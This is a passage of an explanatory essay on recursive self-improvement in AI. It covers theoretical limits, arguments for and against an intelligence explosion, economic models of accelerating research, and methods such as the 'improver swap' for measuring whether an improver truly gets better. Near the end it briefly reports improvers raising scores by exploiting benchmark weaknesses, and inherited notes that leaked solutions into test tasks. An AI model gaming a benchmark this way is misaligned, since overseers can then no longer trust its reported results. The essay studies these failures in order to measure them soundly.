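The next version can do the same, producing a series of versions. The paper conjectures that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this structure. It calls this requirement the introspection threshold, by analogy with von Neumann's critical size. Even if the conjecture is true, the system's performance won't necessarily rise.

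According to the paper's first theorem, such a program can reach every possible source code through a finite series of self-modifications, so no part of it is immune to change. The proof shows only that for any given program, good or bad, some choice of evaluator and modifier leads to it, which has little to do with improvement. To reach a chosen target, the proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that counts through all possible texts until the target comes up. But by the paper's own definition, a program's evaluator and modifier determine its next version, so each program follows a single path, and one whose modifier returns the same code never changes.

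Another theorem is that no procedure can decide, for every possible successor, whether it is an improvement. This follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out any general test for what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks. Moser and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to build a program that a given gate misjudges. Suppose the current program outputs 0 and the right answer is 1. The candidate runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way, because it accepts a candidate that is no better than the current program or rejects one that is better. Adding randomness to the gate or hiding its code doesn't remove the problem.

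These results rule out a gate that is perfect for all programs, but they don't rule out useful gates or self-improvement itself. A gate that limits each candidate's running time avoids the trap, because the candidate would run out of time before it finished running the gate.

Zhang and colleagues also show that if *V* checks proofs and *M* searches for them, their program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine. The optimality theorem and the limits on what a Gödel machine can prove then apply to their program too.

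According to the paper, current language models have only "quasi-introspection", or partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves. They can often judge which questions they will answer correctly, but evidence is mixed on whether they have inside knowledge of their own workings. In one experiment the paper cites, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour. However, a study of 21 models found no sign of such inside knowledge. Self-correction often stops helping after a few rounds and sometimes makes errors worse.

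The paper suggests structural reasons for this. A model can't normally read its weights, which are far too large to fit in the text it can process at once. It can reason at length by writing text, but that text doesn't simulate the weights. Weights stored in a computer are finite strings of digits that a program can copy exactly, so the real difficulty is understanding them. The paper is therefore wrong to argue that a model could describe such weights only approximately because they are numbers and not symbols.

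### Does a program need a complete description of itself?

Zhang and colleagues support their conjecture with a theorem about programs that can write any content into any part of their own code and leave the rest unchanged. If such a program must output its whole next version, it has to write out all of its code even when it changes nothing. Unless it receives that code from outside, it must contain a complete description of itself in compressed or quoted form, as a quine does.

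The theorem makes strong assumptions. A program may be able to improve without being able to make every possible change to itself. It can also edit one line of its own file in place without being able to reproduce the rest. The paper treats a program that gets its code from outside as dependent on external help, but reading a file is very limited help, and all the ideas for what to change could still come from the program.

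A system can also build a successor instead of editing itself. Suppose a language model writes a new training program, trains ten networks with it, and keeps the one that is best at producing further successors. The model would need to know about training and about measuring results, but it wouldn't need a description of its own weights. If the chosen network were a better improver than the model, this would be strong self-improvement. MetaRSI comes close to this. Its updated improver beat the original in one test, although Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that language models have complete self-knowledge. One test is little evidence of the *sustained* improvement that their conjecture concerns, but it shows that an improver can get better without crossing their threshold.

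A system also doesn't have to predict its successor's behaviour in detail. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its makers couldn't predict its moves, but they had good reason to believe the moves were aimed at winning because they knew how it searched for them. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* adds that a self-model with every detail would have to be as big as the agent. A compact program can reproduce its full text, as a quine does, but simulating the program step by step takes at least as much work as running it. A simulated run that an evaluator scores is itself a kind of test, so the program in Zhang and colleagues' model also improves by experiment.

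Yudkowsky requires that a seed AI be able to use its model of itself to work better, which matters more than whether the model is complete. A quine contains a complete description of itself but can only print it. Partial self-knowledge can meet the requirement. Suppose one random change in a thousand helps, but one in twenty helps among changes aimed at a known fault. A system that can find its faults then needs a fiftieth as many trials.

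A program that relies on experiment can get worse through a series of successful tests, a weakness that proof was meant to avoid. Moser and colleagues construct a case with 100 tasks and a time limit on each. The first program can solve all 100 tasks but always too slowly, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast at one task and unable to do another, which raises the score by one. After 50 updates the score is 50, and the program can solve only half of the tasks it could solve at the start. No update involves cheating, and the gate measures each increase correctly. Testing the versions again with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

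## Can recursive improvement be sustained? Arguments for and against

A program that tests its successors has no guarantee that the next one will be better. Even if most of them are, the improvement might continue for hundreds of generations or fade after three. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued step by step that it could continue. Critics have tried to show that it must stop, mostly with arguments from logic and the theory of computation. More recently, economists have asked how much extra progress a better AI researcher brings.

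### From one better machine to many

Good's argument of 1965 left open whether an ultraintelligent machine's successor could also design something better than itself. Chalmers gives a reason to think that it could. In Yampolskiy's summary, the argument starts from an AI that can build a slightly better one. It goes roughly as follows:

1. An AI, called AI₀, can build AI₁, which is slightly more intelligent than AI₀.
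2. An increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design AIs. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.
3. So AI₁ can build AI₂, which exceeds AI₁ by at least the same proportion as AI₁ exceeded AI₀.
4. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to every later generation, so some AIₙ is superintelligent.

If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, AIₙ is 1.1ⁿ times as intelligent as AI₀. Intelligence doubles within eight generations and grows a hundredfold within 49.

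The argument depends almost entirely on its second premise. Without it, every AI could build a better one and the total improvement could still be small. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, no generation will be more than about 21% above AI₀.

The premise also assumes that intelligence has a definite scale on which "10% more" means something. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess ratings. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If each new chess program gains 100 Elo points, its strength on the basic measure rises by about 78%. The proportionality thesis then seems true on the basic measure but false on the Elo scale, where 100 points is a shrinking share of the total. However, a series that grows without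 limit on one of these scales also does so on the other, so choosing between them doesn't affect whether improvement ever stops.

Chalmers also considered what Yampolskiy calls the correlation obstacle. The abilities we care about might not correlate with the ability to design better software, so even after a long series of improvements in design ability, the systems might not be much better at anything else. Any ability that does correlate with design ability should grow with it. Yampolskiy points out that this could lead to "an explosion of funniness" if a sense of humour is one of those abilities.

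Yudkowsky compares the same step to climbing a ladder. From each rung, an AI can see some ways to improve itself, and he asks whether these are enough to lift it to the next rung, where it can see new ones. If they aren't, it makes all the improvements it can see and stops, even if there are many more rungs above it.

Yudkowsky calls it a cascade when one development leads to another, and a cycle when the later development also helps with the first, so that the sequence can repeat. A cascade may just use up opportunities that were already there, like a row of falling dominoes, which makes it a weaker process than sustained improvement. Sustained improvement requires each gain to bring new opportunities within reach.

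Yudkowsky allowed that recursive improvement might not sustain itself. He named three possible outcomes, "fizzle", "combust" and "explode", and considered a case in which returns grow only logarithmically with investment. With base-2 logarithms, investing 65,536 units of effort returns 16 units. Reinvesting those 16 units returns 4, and further rounds return 2, then 1, then nothing.

### Could the program solve the problem all along?

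Yampolskiy offers a short proof that no program can deliberately improve itself. Suppose a program R₁ cannot solve a certain problem, but it rewrites its own code and the new version can. The rewriting could count as part of R₁'s solution, so R₁ could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. Informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent is already as capable as the one it produces.

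The proof uses "can solve" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a program can solve a problem if its present code would do so in a reasonable time. In the broad sense, it can solve any problem that it or a later version will ever solve. Suppose R₁ would need a thousand years to solve a problem with its present code, but it can write R₂ in a day, and R₂ solves the problem in an hour. R₁ can't solve the problem in the narrow sense but can in the broad sense, without contradiction.

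If a program's abilities include everything it will ever lead to, the proof shows only that the program cannot exceed that total. This is true of any process and doesn't prevent improvement. The same definition would imply that a child who will one day learn calculus can already do it, and that Samuel's checkers program played well from its first game.

*Contra Anton* presents a related argument that a machine can only build machines it could simulate, so building them seems pointless. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* replies that this may be right given unlimited time, but that the new machine can run much faster than the simulation.

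Yampolskiy also suggests that a system might be unable to produce more intelligence for the same reason that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. Conservation of energy rules out such a machine, but nobody has found a similar law for intelligence. A better sorting program sorts more data with the same electricity, and evolution produced people from ancestors that had no intelligence.

### Mahoney's model and the limit on complexity

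Mahoney asked for a model of recursive self-improvement in June 2008 and wrote one himself that September. In Yampolskiy's account, the model starts with a goal, a function *G* that scores every possible output. *P*(*t*) is the output of program *P* after *t* steps, or 0 if it has not finished. A program has the goal *G* if its output's score never falls and keeps rising as the program gets more time. Roughly, program *Q* improves on *P* if both have the same goal and *Q* scores higher in the same time.

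An improving sequence is an endless series of programs *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃, … in which each program improves on the one before it. Mahoney calls *P*₁ recursively self-improving if each program in the series outputs the next when given the special input −1.

Mahoney then asked how complex these programs can become. The algorithmic complexity of a program, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. One way to produce *P*ₙ is to store *P*₁ and run this loop:

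1. Give the current program the input −1.
2. Replace it with the program that it writes.
3. Repeat until there have been *n* − 1 replacements.

The loop has a fixed length and so does *P*₁. Only the number *n* gets longer, and writing *n* in binary takes about log₂ *n* digits. So the complexity of *P*ₙ is at most

*K*(*P*₁) + log₂ *n* + a small overhead

After a billion generations, the second term is only about 30 bits. Mahoney concluded that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

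The derivation is sound, but complexity is a poor measure of capability. Adding a million random digits to a program makes it much more complex but no more useful. A short program can find perfect moves in chess by examining every possible game, given far more time than anyone has. A program that chose equally good moves within a second would be far more useful, but it need not be much more complex, because the slow program could in principle generate it. Algorithmic complexity does not account for running time, and running faster is one of the main ways a program could improve itself.

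Mahoney's own model shows the same thing. Let the goal be to print a large number, and let *P*ₙ print *n* × *t*. Each program scores higher than the one before it, without limit, although complexity grows only as log *n*. The example also shows that the model doesn't require its programs to be intelligent. In an exchange with Denis (2008, *A model of RSI*), Mahoney conceded that his definitions did not distinguish a self-rewriting program from an ordinary program that does better when it gets more time.

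Some people make the stronger claim that a machine can't build anything more complex than itself. In the discussion Mahoney started in June 2008, Peter de Blanc gave the counterexample of a machine that copies itself and adds one to the model number stored in the copy. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines are as simple as the original. Some descendant must therefore be the first to exceed the original in complexity, and its parent built something more complex than itself. Thomas McCabe agreed but thought this missed the point. The relevant theorem limits the complexity of a program's output to the combined complexity of the program and its *input*, plus a small constant. McCabe added that a billion computers are about as complex as one, but nobody would expect them to be no more useful.

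Mahoney's bound applies only to a program that receives no input. A system that reads books, talks to people or measures the physical world takes in new information, and each bit of it raises the limit. McCabe considered the issue moot for this reason. Mahoney wanted to exclude outside information because he thought this distinguished self-improvement from education or evolution. But most AI developers aren't trying to build a program without input. Their models learn from enormous collections of text and from the results of experiments, so the limit has little bearing on them.

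### Does a system have to understand itself?

Hall reported that the idea became known as the "bootstrap fallacy" after decades of failure. He later argued that the process needs greater-than-human ability to get started. Yampolskiy calls this a kind of "Catch 22", since people would first have to build the superior machine that self-improvement was supposed to give them. He also suggests that human ability might not be enough because human programmers already carry their own source code, as DNA, yet still don't understand how it makes them intelligent.

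However, people are a poor test case, because they can't copy a brain, change one part, run both versions and delete the worse one. Yampolskiy himself lists copying, easy editing and working without breaks among the advantages an AI programmer would have over a human one. The early failures are also weak evidence, because those programs knew very little about programming or anything else.

A related worry is that any system complex enough to improve itself might be too complex to understand itself. A squirrel, for example, can't understand how its own brain works. The problem could also get worse as the system improves, if understanding itself takes exponentially more intelligence as its complexity increases. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

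The same reply applies to the Munchausen obstacle as to Zhang and colleagues' introspection threshold. A system can build and test a successor without fully understanding itself. Engineers have made neural networks far more capable without knowing what most of the weights do. A system that understood itself poorly would still need extra trials, so the obstacle could slow improvement even if it never stopped it.

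### Judging something more intelligent

Improvement by experiment requires a way to recognise a better version. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for this, but Yampolskiy accepts that a system can avoid the problem by designing programs for a particular purpose instead of picking them from all possible programs. He makes a similar point about the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no search method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. These theorems count against a search with no information about where to look, but a competent designer has some of that information.

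Yampolskiy considers how a system could test intelligence above its own level to be an unsolved problem. The difficulty resembles that of a teacher marking an exam in a subject they don't know. But many problems are much harder to solve than to check. Finding the prime factors of a very long number can be practically impossible, but a computer can check proposed factors almost instantly by multiplying them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI run that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The checker is a fairly simple program that could not have found any of the proofs itself.

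Contests can reveal improvement without a separate measure of skill. If a chess program's successor beats it in 70 games out of 100, the successor is stronger. Neither contests nor automatic checks work well for judgments such as whether a research direction is promising, where the answer may take years to emerge and people disagree about it even then. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and that performance may level off on other tasks. If so, a system could keep improving at mathematics and programming after it had stopped improving at other tasks.

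The part of a system that controls its improvement is especially hard to test. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis observed that no higher part exists to judge changes to this top level. The system could instead compare the successors that the old and new versions build, as in an improver swap. This is slow and resource-intensive, because judging a single change takes at least one generation.

### Errors that build up

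Even good tests miss some mistakes. Yampolskiy worries that small errors will accumulate from one generation to the next, much as mutations do in living things. An error that does no immediate harm is hard to notice, and later versions may build on it. Eventually the errors could make the software malfunction, misjudge its successors or break down completely. If each generation has a 1% chance of introducing a serious undetected fault, the chance of at least one in a hundred generations is about 63%.

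Errors need not accumulate without limit, because each version of the software can also fix errors it inherits. Suppose each version fixes 20% of its inherited errors and adds ten new ones. The total settles at 50, since 20% of 50 is ten. If each version fixes only 2%, the total settles at 500, and the process can continue as long as the software still works with that many errors.

But this reply depends on the rate of repair staying the same, and a fault in the tests would lower it. The system would then miss more faults, including further faults in its tests. Developers can keep old versions and an independent set of tests for comparison, but these reveal only the kinds of failure somebody thought to test for. This is one of the harder arguments against sustained improvement to dismiss. The process may still succeed, but even a long series of successful generations wouldn't show that it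 was safe from this kind of failure.

### Ceilings

Physics limits how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can perform, and the speed of light limits how fast the parts of a computer can communicate. No self-improving system can get past these limits. Yampolskiy presents them as an argument against unlimited improvement but agrees that we are far from reaching them. A system that reached these limits would still look superintelligent to us.

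Some tasks leave less room for improvement. Researchers have solved checkers, so Samuel's program could never have improved beyond perfect play. Other problems have no general solution at any level of intelligence. For a large class of problems in between, computer scientists believe no fast method always finds the best answer. Yampolskiy concludes that any improvement on these must come from more hardware, not more intelligence. This is too pessimistic, because programmers have often found better methods for the cases that come up in practice, even when the worst cases remained hard. The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argues that future machines will solve the problems people can solve, only much faster and more reliably. Even if he is right, a machine that did a century of human research in a year would have improved a great deal.

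Ord distinguishes several ceilings that could end an AI's rapid self-improvement long before it reaches physical limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program for the same chip. Training data may lack information that nobody has written down. An AI could also get stuck because of a flaw in its original design.

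Estimates of how much further software can improve are very uncertain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that, once an AI could take over AI research completely, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its effective limits. At the recent pace of roughly tenfold a year, this would be 6 to 16 years of progress. Forethought says the estimate involves "a fair amount of guesswork".

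Yampolskiy conjectures that all self-improving systems will converge on the same design, whatever they were like at first. If intelligence has an upper limit, he argues, they will all eventually reach it. They will then try to run faster by making their code smaller, until each finds the smallest program with that level of ability. He expects this program to be a practical approximation of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally rational agent that no real computer can run.

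The conjecture assumes that intelligence has a maximum, that only one smallest program reaches it, and that the systems are general rather than specialised for different environments. Yampolskiy acknowledges that it fails without them. The conjecture also assumes that smaller code is faster, which is often false. For example, the shortest program that plays perfect chess is probably one of the slowest.

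### When does research speed itself up?

None of these objections shows that improvement must stop soon, and Chalmers's induction shows that it will continue only if each gain is large enough. Researchers can try to measure the size of the gains. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They avoided the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for anything from slight feedback to full automation, as two of the nine economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, explain in a summary for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

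The model is about algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute developers need to train an AI to a given level. Better algorithms had cut the compute needed to match an early measure of the 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 by 2026. Higher efficiency gives developers a more capable AI, which helps them find further improvements in efficiency. The condition for this loop to accelerate by itself is

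*a* × *b* × *c* > 1

where:

- *a* is the percentage gain in efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort, allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find;
- *b* is the percentage gain in effective research effort from an AI that is 1% more capable;
- *c* is the percentage gain in capability from algorithms that are 1% more efficient.

If the product is above 1, a 1% gain in efficiency leads, after one pass through the loop, to a further gain of more than 1%. If it is below 1, each gain leads to a smaller one. This condition is similar to requiring *uh* to stay above 1 in the simple model of weak and strong self-improvement, except that here people can still do part of the research.

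Without help from AI, most industries clearly don't meet the condition. In fields from farming to computer chips, steady progress has required more and more researchers, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. So even if machines can design better machines, Good's "unquestionable" intelligence explosion doesn't follow, because further improvements might get harder to design faster than the machines get better at designing them.

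For AI, the economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, which makes *a* equal to 1. By their estimate of *c*, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For progress to continue at this pace without more people or compute, those seven points must roughly triple the research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15%.

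The actual figure seems to have been lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public models gained 16 points. Engineers at the company reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI had no effect on their productivity at the start of the period, this works out at a compounded gain of 9% per point. At that rate, a seven-point improvement would less than double research effort, short of the required tripling. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it is the engineers' own estimate and covers only part of the research process.

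Other inputs could change the answer. The same paper lists a recent estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort had still only tripled, *a* would be about 2.1, and each point would need to add only about 7%. The condition would then hold even at 9%. But research effort may have grown faster than Whitfill and Cunningham assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is therefore useful mainly for showing which quantities matter. The two economists call it rough, expect *b* to rise as models improve, and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

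Forethought's estimate for a similar quantity, the returns to AI research once AI does all of it, ranges from 0.4 to 3.6. The median is 1.2, slightly above the point where progress begins to accelerate, so small errors in such estimates would reverse the prediction of acceleration.

### Compute, bottlenecks and time

The returns may also change as AI improves. If AI helps with only one part of the research, the other parts soon limit overall progress. For example, if training a model involves two processes that take 50 hours each, speeding up only one of them can't cut the total from 100 hours to less than 50, however good AI becomes at it. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the easy part is nearly done.

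Compute could be such a bottleneck. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and the rest for the final training of its models. A thousand extra AI researchers would be much less useful if they all had to wait for the same machines. Some algorithmic improvements may also work only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing.

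Nobody knows how closely this describes real AI. Researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large training runs because their compute kept growing, and they might find other kinds of algorithms if that growth stopped. A company with more capable AI can also earn more and buy more compute. The economists' fuller model includes this as another feedback loop, though Yampolskiy would not count the purchases themselves as self-improvement.

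Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. He uses a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease:

*R* = *χa*/*σ*

In this formula, *a* is how much a more capable AI could raise later research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and other delays on the way to a successor, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. When *R* is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, they shrink. Hiring more people or buying more compute can make progress faster without changing *R*. So AI can improve quickly even when *R* is below 1, and may improve slowly at first when *R* is above 1. *R* may not stay above 1, because *σ* rises as the opportunities in one line of research run out.

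In Burtsev's model, whether a system is self-amplifying also depends on where its boundary is drawn. Suppose two companies each have an *R* of 0.7 on their own, and each also picks up gains from the other with a strength of 0.5. Their combined *R* is 1.2, so the industry could be self-amplifying even though neither company is.

The duration of each cycle sets another limit. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, a founder of machine learning theory, imagined AI taking over the work of doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling took two years, the faster AI would need one year for the second, half a year for the third and so on, completing infinitely many doublings in four years. Ord argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time, which many economic models allow, requires cycles that shrink towards zero in this way, and that larger gains per cycle are not enough.

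Real cycles probably can't shrink that far, because training a model or making a chip takes some minimum time. If Solomonoff's doublings could never take less than a month, they would reach that limit after about four years. Speed would then double every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year, until some other limit stopped it. Ord thinks this kind of path is plausible, with growth speeding up while the cycles get shorter, then continuing at a steady high rate and finally levelling off. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect an S-shaped curve but say it is unknown where the curve would bend. Ord adds that AI research could become dangerously fast even without such growth. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed the same, each year would bring a decade of progress.

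For the same reason, Ord doubts that anyone could confirm an explosion from measurements over a limited period. If an AI's capabilities grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, growth would be speeding up. But no one could tell from these figures whether the acceleration would last, because that depends on returns at capability levels that no AI has reached yet.

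## What evidence would tell weak from strong self-improvement

An experiment can show whether an improver has become more capable so far, which is an easier question than whether AI progress will keep accelerating. The experimenters have to decide what counts as the system, measure its improver directly, and rule out other reasons for higher scores.

### What counts as the system

A test can treat successive versions of a program as one self-improving system if each version produced the next, which then took over its job. The test can use this rule without solving Yampolskiy's puzzle about what "self" means once a program has replaced most of its code.

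It is harder to decide how much of a system's surroundings to count as part of the system. Liu and colleagues count the model and its scaffold as the agent, and its tasks and rules as the environment. Someone could also treat an AI company's researchers, hardware and data as parts of one larger system.

Suppose that a company lets its model edit its own scaffold for six months while the weights stay frozen. By the end, the model and scaffold find twice as many useful scaffold edits per day as they did at the start, with the same compute. The staff also use them to help develop a new model. But the staff spend most of their time waiting for training runs, so the new model costs as much time and money as the last one and brings the same gain. The verdict depends on the system boundary:

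- If the self is the model's weights, there has been no self-improvement, because the weights never changed.
- If the self is the model with its scaffold, this is strong self-improvement, because the system has become better at improving its scaffold.
- If the self is the laboratory with its staff, this is weak self-improvement. The laboratory has a better model but is no better at producing the next one.

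All three verdicts are correct, so a claim about self-improvement is incomplete until it names the system.

The boundary also determines whether self-improvement is direct or indirect, where indirect means that outsiders share the work. In the example, the model and scaffold improve the scaffold directly but contribute to the new model only indirectly. If the system is the whole laboratory, the staff are no longer outsiders, so the same work on the new model is direct. Yampolskiy thought it would be surprising if people and AI together had no advantage in designing AI, since mixed teams had already done very well at chess and theorem proving.

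Neither label indicates how strong the improvement is. Samuel's checkers program adjusted its own formula directly, but its learning routine never got better. If a team of engineers and AI improved its methods every year, that would be strong self-improvement, even if people did much of the work.

People can also remain involved by checking changes they didn't make. Chen, Wang and Qu classify systems by how improvements are validated. A person may review each change, automatic tests may approve changes while people audit the results, or the system may work without human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed describe systems of the second kind.

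### Does the word "self" mislead?

Some critics think most of what people now call recursive self-improvement is not really self-improvement. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, reserves the term for an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on and understands what it is changing. Such an AI might find that its working memory is too small for research and enlarge it. Current models lack this understanding, and when they do AI research, they may be working on a different model. Lermen expects this research to give slower feedback than true self-modification, with more risk that each generation drifts from the goals of the one before.

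A forum discussion, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls the two cases "easy" and "hard". In the easy case, AI researchers replace human ones and build a separate successor. In the hard case, an AI changes its own architecture and keeps all its memories and goals. One commenter doesn't see how creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor. Another sees a continuum and counts a coding tool that writes most of its own code as an early, partial case.

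Salvaggio (2026) raises a different objection in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which is that copies of a model working together tend to converge on the same ideas because they all have the same training. Salvaggio compares this closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, and argues that something has to supply variety and a reliable signal of what is better.

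The reply to these critics is that "self" only describes a loop. People disagree about how strong the loop must be, but two researchers at METR point out that everyone means a loop in which models' abilities affect how models improve. The loop is a better basis for a test because experimenters can check whether it has become more productive without deciding whether a successor is the same individual as its predecessor.

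The critics' distinctions still matter for predicting how fast the loop will run and what goals the resulting systems will have. The term "recursive self-improvement" can also mislead. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that in 13 of the 90 studies that applied it to their own systems, the system was improving something separate from itself.

### Measuring an improver

Different programs may propose, test and install changes, so experimenters should list all the parts of the improver and state which ones can change.

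The most direct measure of an improver's ability is the gain it produces. Chen, Zhu and Zheng write *g*(*s*, *I*) for the average gain when improver *I* works on starting system *s* with a fixed budget. A later improver *I*′ is better at improving that system if

*g*(*s*, *I*′) > *g*(*s*, *I*)

An agent's own score on ordinary tasks is no substitute for this measure.

The Hyperagents experiments use a practical version of this measure called improvement@*k*. A frozen improver receives a starting agent and produces *k* modified versions of it. One set of tasks is used to select the best version, and a separate set to measure how much better it performs than the starting agent. Liu and colleagues warn that two improvers may use very different amounts of resources to produce *k* versions, so using the same *k* for both isn't enough to make the comparison fair.

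Han and colleagues add that researchers can't find an improver's rate of improvement by dividing a final score by the number of rounds. They also want each improver's own gain reported alongside the difference between the gains. An improver that makes systems one point worse is two points better than one that makes them three points worse, but neither improves the systems.

### The improver swap

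In an ordinary run, the improver and the system it works on change together. The original improver works only on the original system, and its fifth successor works only on a system that has already been through five rounds. A larger gain in the later round may mean that the improver has become better or that the system has reached a stage where gains come easily, while a smaller gain may mean that the improver has become worse or that few gains are left.

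Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if each state of the system always comes with the same improver, no number of ordinary runs can distinguish these explanations. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because no run ever pairs an improver with a system from another stage. An improver swap creates the missing pairs:

1. Save the original improver and its fifth successor, and freeze both.
2. Give each one an identical copy of the same starting system.
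3. Allow both the same compute, time and data.
4. Score the systems they produce on tasks that neither improver has used.
5. Repeat the comparison often enough to see how much the results vary by chance.

Suppose the original improver adds 4 points. If each generation makes the improver 20% better, the fifth successor should add 4 × 1.2⁵, or about 10 points. If self-improvement is weak, the fifth successor should add about 4, the same as the original.

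Giving two improvers starting systems with equal scores does not ensure a fair comparison, because one system may be easier to improve. Suppose that systems A and B both score zero, but any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B, perhaps because B needs only one small repair. An early improver given A would seem far worse than a late one given B, even if they were equally good. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore require that both improvers start from identical copies of a system or work through the same set of starting systems.

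Chance can hide even a large difference between two improvers. Suppose their true gains are 4 and 10 points, and each one's results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. With three runs each, the measured difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so a comparison could easily miss the true difference of 6. With twelve runs each, the standard error falls to about 2.

This is an obstacle because every run may involve hundreds of experiments. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, call the swap an "ignition test". In their view, a self-improved agent should take over as the improver only if it does the job better than the agent that produced it. Their test, on AIDE², was inconclusive, and they considered a decisive one too expensive. The newer improver reached its final level in about half as many steps but finished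 no higher, so experimenters should decide before the test whether they are measuring speed or the final result.

A new improver may also work well only with the system it developed alongside, or it may have collected better data. Han and colleagues suggest trying the old and new improvers on several starting systems and, where possible, giving each the data the other collected. If the new improver performs better only with its own data, the data may explain the gain.

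Researchers often make an easier comparison, between a run in which the improver can change and one in which it stays frozen. This tests whether letting the improver change was worthwhile overall. But the improvers in the two runs are soon working on different systems, so the comparison doesn't show that the final improver would beat the original if both started from the same system.

Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found only four that made a proper swap, comparing an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets. Another three used identical starting points but did not state that the budgets matched, and seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one. Nine made some other comparison, such as with a different method, and three made none. The new process did better in 22 of the 23 studies that made a comparison,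 but most of those results can't show that the improver itself got better.

### Compute, data and human labour

Most AI systems would improve over a year even if their improvers stayed the same. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute and spending on compute grows about 2.5-fold, so the total amount of compute grows nearly fourfold. Algorithms also become about three times as efficient, which brings the combined effect to the equivalent of roughly ten times as much compute. Anyone who compares this year's laboratory with last year's has to separate the algorithmic progress from the extra hardware, then check whether the same research effort produced more progress.

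Research now also uses more compute. Willison (2026) discusses a chart in which AI spending per researcher, apparently at OpenAI, rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. If those researchers got more done, one reason could be that they used much more AI, even if each dollar's worth was no better at research.

"The same budget" can mean several things. Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish the cost of running the finished system, the cost of searching for improvements, and the total cost, including failed attempts and human work. A fair swap must match the search cost. Researchers should also check what the same budget would have achieved without recursion, for example by letting the original improver try more changes. Only 37% of the 90 studies included a matched-budget comparison.

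The compute used to develop the new improver should be counted separately from how well it performs. If development took 100 units of compute and the new improver saves 5 units per round, it takes 20 rounds to recover the compute spent. It may be a better improver from the start, but developing it is worthwhile only if the process lasts at least that long.

Data and stored experience are harder to judge. A later improver may do better because it has kept notes on what worked before. Those notes can be a legitimate part of the improver, since learning from experience is one way to get better at a job, but they must not contain answers to the test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng rejected a comparison from the SwarmRSI system because its inherited notes carried parts of solutions into the new tasks.

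Human labour is easy to overlook when people intervene only occasionally. In one robotics experiment, people repaired the scaffold about twice for every change to the robot's skills that the system accepted. If experimenters treat the staff as outside the system, they should count staff hours as an input and record whether the staff chose goals, fixed faults or approved changes. If they treat the staff as part of the system, the teams on both sides of the swap should be equally large and experienced.

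### Unseen tasks and other domains

An improver can raise its score by finding weaknesses in a benchmark instead of making a better system, so the final test should use tasks that played no part in choosing changes, adjusting settings or deciding which version to report. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found such a test in 60% of 90 studies in their main count, but in 45% of a smaller sample checked by hand.

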